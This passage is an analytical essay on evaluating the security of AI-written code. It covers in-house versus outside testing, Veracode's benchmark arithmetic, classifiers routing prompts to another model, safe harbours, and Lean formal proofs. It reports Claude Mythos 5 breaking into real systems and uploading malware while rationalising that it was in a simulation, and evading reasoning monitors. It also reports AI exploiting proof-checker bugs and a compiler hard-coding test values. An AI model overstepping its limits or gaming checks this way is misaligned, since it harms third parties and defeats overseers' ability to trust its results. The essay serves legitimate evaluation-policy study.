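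Meta also released the test's code, so anyone could run it on any model, and outsiders were still doing so in 2026. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review from May of that year, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running set of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models, though the review covers only the parts about misuse. If Meta had wanted to control the evidence, it would hardly have given its competitors and critics the means to produce more.

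It's less clear how much Meta was giving up. Code Llama was free to download, so a bad score lost Meta few direct sales, and OpenAI's models scored badly too. Meta also decided which flaws counted. It used the same detector to select the test cases and mark the answers, so a weakness the detector had no rule for could not lower any model's score.

Anthropic took a bigger risk with its reputation in 2026, when it disclosed the three break-ins that Freedman and Hadfield discuss. It had found them by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, in one break-in, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Unlike Hugging Face, the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions,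 so Anthropic might well have been able to keep them secret.

Anthropic's review may also have exposed a problem at its rival OpenAI. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, which had built the tests. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had let OpenAI's models break into a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in the following week.

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it corrected this account, saying that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident and admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic seems to have gained nothing from this except credibility.

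However, outsiders had a part in these disclosures. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which its staff found only in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute was the first to report another incident with Mythos 5, in the institute's own tests. The disclosures were also voluntary, which is Freedman and Hadfield's objection. A company that behaves well when it has a choice may behave differently under a new chief executive or in a bad quarter.

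It's also uncertain how far this good conduct carries over to generated code. After a break-in, the developer must decide whether to notify the victim. But when a developer finds that its model tends to write unsafe SQL queries, it has no obvious person to notify and no particular day when it must decide, so staying silent is probably easier.

### Fixing flaws and finding them

When a test shows that a model such as Claude or GPT-6 has a bad habit, only its developer can retrain it, because the model's weights aren't public. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, as measured by a test it had kept out of training. OpenAI changed one model's training after finding that the model remembered instructions less reliably during long tasks, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A developer that does its own testing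 can find a fault, retrain the model and test it again without negotiating access or waiting for somebody else's report.

This is a good reason for developers to test a lot, but not for them to be the only testers. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it to the developer, as Irregular did with OpenAI.

In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk about AI systems in general, Longpre (2025) wants developers to test alongside contractors and outsiders, and sees each as making up for what the others lack. Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral student speaking for a group of experts from universities, industry and civil society, calls the developers' own testers "phenomenal" but says they have a lot to cover. By the group's estimate, about a billion people were using these systems, in many languages that nobody on a given team may speak fluently. Outside testers might be doctors, lawyers, journalists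 or hackers, and they will notice things that a company's staff would not.

Tests of generated code must also cover a wide range, with hundreds of weakness classes across many programming languages and frameworks. A defender of in-house testing could answer that a developer no longer needs a person to check every combination, because its models can search for weaknesses. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as bad. Outside groups are unlikely to match the scale of that search soon.

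More searching of the same kind may not find a different kind of flaw, though. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. Those that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. A developer that has its model check its own code may have a similar problem, since the model could overlook the same things when checking the code as when writing it.

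Longpre's group proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a way to send each report to every developer it concerns, and legal protection and payment for the people who report them. Companies already offer much of this for ordinary software, and Longpre says Google alone paid out $12 million in a year. Both systems may miss a model's tendency to write insecure code, because the flaws end up in customers' programs rather than the developer's own.

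### How strong buyers' pressure would need to be

The stopping example gives a rough idea of what "strong enough" means. Each find was worth $20,000 to everyone together but only $2,000 to the developer. Lost sales would close that gap if each flaw left in the model cost the developer another $18,000 on average. If outsiders exposed two in five of those flaws, each exposure would have to cost the developer an average of $45,000. The real numbers are unknown. Estimating them would require measuring how often somebody exposes a flaw that the developer missed and how much business the developer then loses.

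The commercial argument for self-testing works only if outsiders also test the code, because a developer has no reason to fear its customers' reaction to flaws that nobody else can find.

The most useful evidence on lost business would come from comparing two models that cost about the same and are equally good at producing working code, where an outsider has shown that one writes clearly less secure code. If firms that use both moved much of their work to the safer model over the next few months, Forrester's argument would look strong. Developers' records of why customers turned them down would also help, if developers published them.

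If the less secure model later improved only on the weakness classes in the published test, its developer would just have responded to the score. A drop in flaws that no public test had covered would be much better evidence that pressure from buyers was working.

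## The case that outside evaluators have conflicts of their own

When buyers rely on outside evaluators to check what developers report, the evaluators' own interests matter. Companies that get more business when flaws look common, such as Veracode, do much of the public testing of generated code. Evaluators with nothing to sell often depend on the developer for access to the model. People who stress these conflicts don't dismiss outside testing, but they think independence is a matter of degree and that calling an evaluator "independent" leaves out too much about what could sway its results.

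### How Veracode tests models

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has published pass rates for generated code since July 2025. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weakness classes. Each task is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. One comment, for example, asks for every column of the `users` table where the ID matches a given value. The model is told to fill the gap, with no mention of security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on any code that compiles, and the model passes if the scanner doesn't find the flaw that the task was designed to elicit.

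The four classes are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which unfiltered input lets an attacker forge entries in a log file. Veracode chose them partly because they are important and partly because a programmer could fulfil the same request with either safe or unsafe code. It left out path manipulation, in which an attacker gets a program to open the wrong file, because the right defence depends on which files the application should open.

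Veracode also chose classes on which its scanner is accurate, so that nobody would need to check the results by hand. That is sensible for a large test, but it means Veracode tests models where its own product works best. Readers also have to trust that the scanner is accurate, because Veracode describes its results on these classes only as "very accurate", whereas Meta published its detector's error rates with CyberSecEval. The scanner doesn't track the order in which statements run, so it can raise false alarms about values that the code cleans before using them.

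Veracode doesn't check whether the code works, so a model could pass an SQL task by leaving out the query. Veracode's staff looked at a small sample and found this was extremely rare.

A more serious problem affects the half of Veracode's tasks that test for cross-site scripting or log injection. To prevent these, a programmer has to know which variables hold untrusted input, and Veracode acknowledges that models "have no way of determining this" from a single function. SQL injection doesn't raise this problem, because using placeholders in a query is always right, whoever supplied the values. Veracode also varied the functions' names and structure so that too many cases wouldn't be obvious.

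A cautious programmer who didn't know where a value came from could clean it anyway, so these tasks do usefully measure how a model handles a value of unknown origin. But cleaning can introduce errors, since a web page that cleans the same name twice may display it as `O&#39;Brien`. An agent working on a real project could often look up where the value came from. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for its July results, specifies that the tests used raw models, not agents.

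Veracode drew a much stronger conclusion in 2025, that language models were unlikely ever to do this kind of analysis directly, and added that its own engine does it very precisely. The prediction may turn out to be right, but Veracode was predicting that a rival technology wouldn't catch up with its own product.

### How the choice of classes sets the headline

In summer 2026, Veracode reported an average pass rate of 56%, with GPT-5.5 the best model at 68%. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain, to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the results the next day. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) gives the autumn rates for each class. The averages of the class rates below are simple arithmetic and don't come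 from Veracode.

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four classes | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Mean without log injection | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| Average that Veracode published | 55% | 56% | 62% |

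The headline score depends largely on which vulnerability classes the test includes. In spring, a test with only SQL injection and cryptography would have given 84%, and a test with only the other two classes would have given 14%. Dropping only log injection raises the mean by 12 points, twice the improvement that Veracode announced in October.

Veracode doesn't seem to have chosen the four vulnerability classes to make models look bad, since models handle two of them well. It also uses the same four in every edition, so it can't switch to whichever look worst. But weighting them equally is still a choice that affects the overall result. A buyer would want to weight each class by how often it comes up in real work and how much damage it does, and "nearly half of AI code is insecure" is true only of these four classes weighted equally.

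The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the class rates. Each class has 20 tasks, so the overall average should equal the mean of the four class rates. In spring that mean was 49%, but Veracode published 55%. Its exclusion of code that fails to compile could account for only part of the gap. Over 95% of recent output compiles, so even if every failure had been in the two difficult classes, leaving them out would have raised the average only to about 51%.

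The gap was wider in autumn. Vonk averaged the 18 models' scores and got 62.1%, which matches the headline figure, but the class rates average 50.4% and the language rates 52.9%. These figures couldn't all describe the same 18 models if every task counted equally. The average would reach only 58% even with perfect scores on the other two classes, given the autumn rates for cross-site scripting and log injection.

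One possible explanation is that the class rates pool every model tested since 2025, while the headline figure covers only the newest. If there were 150 earlier models, 18 new ones would have to average about 43% on cross-site scripting to lift the pooled rate from 15% to 18%. The same calculation gives the new models about 90% on SQL injection, 91% on cryptography and 18% on log injection. The mean of those four figures is about 60%, close to the published 62%. This can't be the full explanation, because the first edition had no earlier models to pool and still reported 55% when its class rates averaged 48%. Rounding in the summer figures could also shift the result by several points. But if the explanation is roughly right, the newest models have improved at preventing cross-site scripting far more than the three-point rise suggests.

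The leaders' scores support the same conclusion. With equal weights, a model that passed every SQL and cryptography task and nothing else would score 50%. More than half of the models tested in summer scored close to that, between 50% and 53%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored 73%, so they must have passed at least 46% of the tasks in the two difficult classes.

The rise from 56% to 62% doesn't show that any given model improved. Veracode tested 11 models in summer and 18 in autumn, so stronger new models may account for much of the rise. The October release also gives the previous record as 68%, although Veracode's own 2025 update lists GPT-5 Mini at 72%. Compared with 72%, the new record is a gain of one point, which is less than a single task is worth. The error overstates the models' progress, which doesn't obviously help Veracode sell scanners, so an interested party's errors don't always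 favour it.

Veracode's commercial interest is easier to see in its advice. The July release recommends its products Veracode Fix and Package Firewall. In October, according to Vonk, Veracode concluded that a mid-tier model combined with its scanner beats a top model without one. The advice may well be sound, but the test is weak evidence for it, because code that Veracode's scanner has already checked will naturally do well when the same scanner grades it.

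Other outsiders have stakes too. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Checkmarx, which also sells security tools, paid for a study of four models but said it hadn't designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. Academics don't sell security tools, but a paper showing that models write dangerous code is probably easier to publish than one showing that their code is safe. Vonk discloses that Opus 5.5, one of the joint winners, helps build the website where the analysis appears.

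### When the developer controls what outsiders can test

An evaluator with no stake in the result can still reach a wrong one if it can't tell which model it is testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed it. Evaluators who connected through the API, the interface for other software, received a refusal and could then send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the task as failed.

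Evaluators handled this differently. Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores with Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. The group running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its secret questions.

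The choice of method barely changed Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index (75.14% and 74.92%), but it made a large difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second on that test with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions.

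Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions about cybersecurity, which gave security researchers particular reason to worry. Anthropic describes the classifiers as safety measures, and nothing suggests that it aimed them at evaluators. They may have been too strict at first. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). But they affect measurement whatever Anthropic's motive. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that some of the safety measures changed the model without notifying the user. That could be worse for an evaluator than a refusal, which shows up in the results.

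Getting Anthropic to switch the classifiers off wouldn't alone have solved the evaluators' problem because, as the Batch article points out, they would then have measured a model that the public couldn't use. With the classifiers on, they measured something that Anthropic could adjust at any time. Anthropic then withdrew the model, and outsiders couldn't repeat their tests while it was unavailable.

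By contrast, Compagna (2026) of Endor Labs, another company that sells software security tools, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks based on fixing real security flaws and reported no refusals, though the model ranked only mid-table. If the refusal rate on such tasks had been 8%, a run of 200 without a refusal would have been practically impossible, so something about the set-up must have been different. Requests to repair code may be less likely to trigger a classifier than direct questions about hacking. But Endor Labs ran its test in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 automatically took over flagged prompts, so the test could have finished without any refusals even if Opus 4.8 had written some of the code. Checking whether that happened would require the logs.

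### Terms of use and the safe harbour proposal

The bans on safety research that Bommasani and colleagues found in developers' terms of use can deter outsiders from running tests. This probably matters less for tests for ordinary security flaws than for other safety research. Someone who asks for a login function and scans the result is using the model much as any customer would. A researcher who asks the model to write attacks, or searches for wording that makes it produce unsafe code, looks much more like an attacker, and a ban on bypassing safeguards can apply to both.

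Terms can also restrict publication. Oracle's database licence has long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. If an AI developer had such a clause and enforced it, the developer could approve the good results and block the rest. Outside testing could then make the public evidence more misleading, because the public would see only the good results, published under an outsider's name.

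Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Bommasani and colleagues support safe harbours for outside evaluators as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

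Deciding who qualifies for a safe harbour is difficult, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A developer that makes the decision can turn away its critics, so a university or another outside body should decide instead. A safe harbour also wouldn't have solved the problem with Fable 5, where evaluators faced refusals and answers from a substitute model rather than lawsuits. An evaluator with full legal protection would still have had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

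### Money, access, expertise and freedom to publish

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who use their own judgement about methods and findings, and who report the results without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. The paper's framework examines power, access, adequacy and independence, and it distinguishes the power to decide what to test from control over the computers, data, funding and models. Adan and colleagues applied it to 12 African projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. None of these tested code written by models, but the framework's distinctions help to separate four things that are often grouped together as "independent".

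An evaluator's funding can create a conflict of interest when the provider being tested can withdraw it. The framework treats a research grant as under the evaluator's control, since a provider can't withdraw it at will, but treats a provider's free credits as only partly under its control. OpenAI, for example, gave free credits to Uhura, an African benchmark that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The team would need new credits or other funds to test the next models, though this doesn't make Uhura's results wrong.

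Access includes being able to run the tests, as well as permission to use the model. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran them. There is no record of Canada's institute running models in any of the exercises either, so a country's wealth doesn't fully explain who runs the tests. Someone who designs a test but receives only the results can't easily check whether a different model answered some of the questions.

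A lack of expertise can be an obstacle even when equipment is cheap. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study that ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but they had no part in designing the evaluation. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority rather than a lack of hardware. Similarly, a team that can pay for a model but can't write its own attacks will probably have to trust someone else's security scanner to test the generated code.

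An evaluator that is free to publish this year's results may still fear losing access next year. Early access like that given to Artificial Analysis is valuable to an evaluator, and the developer decides who gets it. Adan and colleagues cite researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that dependence on industry resources can compromise findings even without explicit censorship.

In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Only two projects rated high on independence, and both controlled their resources as well as the design. Adan and colleagues caution that this link between resources and independence follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

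By these standards Veracode is fairly independent. It sets its own tasks, owns its scanner, employs specialists and has run the series for more than a year. But it also gains when models do badly, and the framework measures only the influence other parties have over an evaluator. A university team that relies on a developer's credits has no scanner to sell, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Ranking one above the other would be misleading without saying which kind of influence matters for the result in question.

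### When opposite biases help

One reply is that readers don't need neutral evaluators if they can hear from evaluators with opposing interests. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out a version of this idea in 1986. When two parties want opposite decisions and both know the same checkable facts, each fact helps one of them, and that party will disclose it. A developer would publicise the 82% for SQL injection, a scanner company would publicise the 13% for log injection, and a buyer would learn both.

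This works only for facts that both sides have. Before a release, outsiders have little to disclose unless the developer has given them access, and Fable 5's classifiers limited what they could find out after its release. It also doesn't help with flaws that neither side has measured. Veracode's test omits path manipulation, and a developer has no commercial reason to volunteer a bad result on it.

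Buyers can't reliably correct for opposite biases by taking the midpoint of two results, either. In the earlier example of a model whose code is 60% secure, a developer that publishes the best of five results reports 65.8% on average, and a scanner company that publishes the worst of five would report 54.2%. The midpoint is 60%, but only because both had the same number of results to choose from. If the developer had run only two tests, it would report 62.8% on average and the midpoint would fall to 58.5%. The error could be far larger if each side also chose which weakness classes to test, since the rates for different classes in Veracode's test differ by more than 70 points.

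Open methods are much more useful, because they let readers check the work of an evaluator they don't trust. Veracode published its rates for each class, so anyone can recalculate the average without log injection, and Vonk could notice that the figures didn't add up. If all 80 tasks and the models' answers were public, a developer that thought the marking unfair could run another scanner on the same code, and the two companies could argue about particular functions instead of each other's motives.

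Once an evaluator publishes its tasks, though, later scores may reflect memorisation. An evaluator could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping its current tasks secret and publishing them, with the models' answers, when it retires them. Readers would have to trust each new score at first, but they could later check whether the evaluator had marked the answers fairly.

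## The case for proofs that anyone can check

If readers can check a result for themselves, it matters much less who produced it. Leonardo de Moura applies this idea to AI-generated code in the February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura writes that a vendor that provides both the AI and the verification of its output has a conflict of interest, so the verification should be separate from the AI, open source and outside any single vendor's control. De Moura proposes having the AI prove its code correct, with a mathematical proof that a small program can check.

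De Moura has a stake in this too, having created Lean, the programming language and proof system that the essay recommends, and co-founded the non-profit that develops it, the Lean FRO. Slides by Lean FRO (2026) also list de Moura under Amazon, which sells AI coding tools. But if the essay's argument is right, nobody has to trust de Moura either, because anyone can check the proofs.

### How a proof replaces trust

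Formal verification involves a specification (a precise statement of what a program must do), the program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker that accepts or rejects the proof. The safe login function from earlier makes a small example. It resists SQL injection because it sends the database the same query text whatever the visitor types. In Lean, that part of the function and a proof of the property look like this:

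```lean
def query (name password : String) : String :=
  "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"

theorem same_query (n p n' p' : String) :
    query n p = query n' p' := rfl
```

The first two lines are the program. The statement after `theorem` is the specification, which requires the two queries to be identical for any two names and any two passwords. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that both sides are the same once the checker computes them. If the program pasted the name into the query, as the unsafe version did, the checker would reject this proof and any other, because the statement would be false. The names `alice` and `alice' --` would give different queries.

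Proofs about real programs can run to thousands of lines and are hard to find, but checking them is mechanical. Lean's kernel, a few thousand lines of code, accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The rules are the same whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof, so a developer's interest in having its model's code pass doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof.

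Proofs that anyone can check also remove the bias that comes from publishing only the best of several test scores. A developer that tries a thousand proofs and publishes the only one that worked does not overstate its result, because the failed attempts don't make the successful proof less valid.

The kernel could contain an error, so other people have written their own proof checkers. Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares 36 checkers (some are variants of one another) written in languages from Rust to COBOL. In late November 2026, 11 of them, including the official kernel, accepted all 150 valid proofs and rejected all 97 invalid ones.

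### What the zlib proof covers

De Moura's main example is zlib, a compression library written in C that many programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it through the library's existing tests, then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under 1 GB and at any compression level. According to the Lean FRO, by June a newer version had replaced the 1 GB bound with a limit that the caller sets.

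Testing could never establish this, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different files of just 100 bytes. But the theorem is narrower than "zlib is correct". It would also be true of a program whose compression and decompression steps both left the data unchanged. The evidence that Claude's version does the same job as the original comes mostly from the tests.

The theorem covers only data that this compressor produced, which is the bigger gap for security. An attacker can write a malicious file by hand, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that decompressing it won't fill the computer's memory.

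In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* looked for such problems by fuzzing, which means running a program on many partly random inputs to see what breaks. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified, and had Claude attack it. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the application's own Lean code, but it found two flaws outside the proofs. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on and that every proof about a running program assumes is correct. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved.

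The project's own page, *lean-zip* by kim-em, also warns that the streaming functions do not limit how much data they output, so programmers who handle untrusted files must track the output size themselves.

The ordinary C version has had more serious bugs. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) summarises an audit that found a high-severity buffer overflow, and *CVE-2026-85091* (OSV, 2026) records another, published in September. Both were in functions for writing compressed files, which a theorem about compressing and decompressing data in memory wouldn't have covered. Rewriting those functions in Lean would probably have prevented the overflows anyway, because Lean doesn't ordinarily let a program write outside an array. Some of the Lean version's good record is therefore due to the language rather than the theorem.

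*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", but the Lean runtime still needed a patch.

### When the checker is wrong

In May 2026, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach of the company Runtime Verification described using AI to prove properties of cryptographic code. They wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", meaning that it couldn't get a false theorem accepted, because Lean's kernel checked every proof.

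On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian posted. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. The disproof was false and exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in nanoda that nanoda's author had fixed the week before. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) records de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is very good at exploiting such bugs.

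This could happen without the developer intending it. If the developer rewards a model during training whenever the checker accepts a proof, a model that exploits a bug in the checker gets the same reward as one that proves the theorem.

Readers can also misunderstand what a check mark means. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a flaw in a function for cutting up text, with no error in the kernel.

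These incidents weaken the claim that a proof needs no trust, but outsiders can still check a proof more easily than an ordinary security score. Kumar's files were public, so a stranger could find the fault within three days, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof from the start. If a company's private scanner had passed bad code, outsiders would have had nothing to examine. It is therefore safer to run at least two current checkers written by different people. The Lean FRO's roadmap for the six months to February 2027 includes a single command that would recheck a project with every kernel that comes with Lean.

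### Proofs are getting cheap, but specifications are not

Until recently, cost kept proofs out of nearly all commercial software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years to prove correct, about half a day's work per line. Kleppmann expected AI to make proof vastly cheaper. The price matters because users bear most of the cost of flaws, so developers have little reason to pay for expensive proofs.

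The prediction is holding up well. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor that the blog's author wrote in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Several models could each prove four properties of its decoding tables in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the table-building code to make it easier to reason about, and the decompressor runs ten times slower than the standard one. On a larger project, Lean FRO reports that a researcher verified part of the Move programming language in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five or six months without it.

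As proofs get cheaper, the conflict of interest moves to the specification. Suppose the login function sent this query instead:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?
```

The query's text never changes, so the theorem `same_query` still holds, with the same one-word proof. But the query ignores the password, so anyone who knows Alice's name can log in as Alice. A developer that wanted an impressive result could truthfully advertise the code as "proven secure against SQL injection".

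A weak specification therefore works much like a flattering choice of test, except that a reader can see exactly what the developer proved without having to reconstruct how a scanner works. That helps only readers who can understand formal statements and notice what is missing from them. De Moura accepts that somebody has to decide what "correct" means, and argues that a public specification lets others see that decision. He also suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language, but if the explanation comes from the developer's own model, the reader must again trust the developer.

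Most programs have no formal specification. A shopkeeper who asks for an online store, for example, has never written down what the store must not allow. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that programmers rarely write formal specifications, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) considers the effort of writing them a fundamental limit on formal verification.

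AI could write the specifications as well, but so far it's much less reliable at this than at writing code. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models in May on problems from programming competitions. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote an acceptable program 98% of the time and an acceptable specification 57% of the time. It completed 14% of the proofs when given the program and specification, and got all three right for only 7% of the problems.

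The proof score is already a poor guide to what current systems can do. In June, *AxDafny* (2026) reported that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed 92.7% of the proofs in another benchmark that also supplied the program and specification. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) followed in October. Newer models have probably improved on 57% for specifications too. But competition problems state exactly what the program must do, which customers seldom do, so 57% may well be too high for ordinary work.

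Other studies point the same way. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* gave 24 models 40 short descriptions of programs to formalise, and none got all 40 right. In earlier work that *Intent Formalization* (2026) recounts, models wrote conditions that a function's output must satisfy, and these caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. (The models were of GPT-4's generation, so this is more of a floor than a current estimate.)

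A specification can't be proved correct, only tested, because the only more basic thing to compare it with is what people want. For this reason, Senjak (2018), who formalised the compression format behind zlib years before Claude did, checked the result against a standard collection of files. VeriContest similarly tests each specification on correct cases and on altered ones that the specification should reject.

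Such tests are most necessary when one model writes the code, the specification and the proof. The model in *When Talk Isn't Code* that did not check for overlapping fragments could just as easily have left overlaps out of a specification, and its proof would then have passed.

Someone other than the developer could write the specification, which seems feasible for some weakness classes. For example, the rule "No visitor's text ever becomes part of a query" would suit nearly any program with a database, so a public body could write it once for everyone. Path manipulation is harder, because each customer would have to supply the rule for its own application, and many couldn't.

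Proof therefore suits widely shared code with a clear purpose, such as cryptography and compression. Microsoft, for example, is using Lean to verify its cryptographic library. Much of what AI now writes is one-off business software, for which people may be able to prove only a few standard security properties in the near future.

### Evidence that is easier to produce

Readers can check some evidence for themselves even without a proof of correctness. The simplest example is an attack that works. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) examined 3,500 programs written by seven mostly older or smaller models. They founded Cobalt AI and used its tool, so they gain if the programs look bad. But for 1,055 findings, the tool also produced specific values that should trigger the flaw, and readers can try these without trusting the company.

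One of their examples is a C program that reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. But 32-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296, so the result is 4, and the program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion numbers into them.

Anyone can redo this multiplication or object to it. Most current computers do it in 64 bits and get the right answer, so some of the 1,055 findings may be harmless on them. Blain and Noiseux ran seven selected findings, and six produced real faults. The objection concerns a particular line of code, so a reader can settle it by running the program.

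Attacks are much more useful to a developer's critics than to the developer, because surviving them doesn't prove that a program is secure.

An open harness, with public tasks and scoring code, lets outsiders repeat a whole evaluation. The Lean Kernel Arena publishes its raw results and names the exact version of each checker, so a sceptic can download the same program and run it again. Nobody outside the company can do this with a model like Claude or GPT-6, which runs on the developer's computers and may change or disappear. Publishing the generated programs would partly solve this problem, though outsiders would have to trust the developer about which model wrote them.

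A developer can make selective reporting detectable by committing to its tests in advance. It runs the test files through a hash function, which turns each file into a short code, called a hash, that no one could feasibly match with a different file. It publishes the hashes before testing starts and the files afterwards, so anyone can confirm that the files are the same. If the developer committed to five tests this way and reported only one, buyers would know that four results were missing.

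Keeping the files secret until then also helps with de Moura's objection that a system can overfit to any fixed set of tests. The essay's example is a C compiler, built by Anthropic with AI agents, that hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. But a developer that wrote the tests could still train its model on similar tasks. A commitment also can't show that the developer ran each test only once, or that it tested the same model that customers get. An outsider who held the files and ran the tests on the released model could verify both.

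## What developers report and what outside tests find

Developers publish a lot about security when they release a model, but most of it concerns how well the model can attack software. The system cards for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, all from the summer of 2026, describe many such tests, but none lists a test of how often the model's own code contains security flaws. Outsiders who measure these flaws get much less impressive results, so someone who reads only the cards will probably overestimate the code's security, even if every number in the cards is correct.

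### What system cards measure

All five ability tests in the cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 involve finding flaws or attacking software. In one, Anthropic gave the model crashes that an earlier Claude had found in the Firefox browser and asked it to build an attack that could copy a secret file. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, up from 22 for Opus 4.8. Another, ExploitBench, starts from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It scores how far the model gets from triggering a flaw towards full control of the program.

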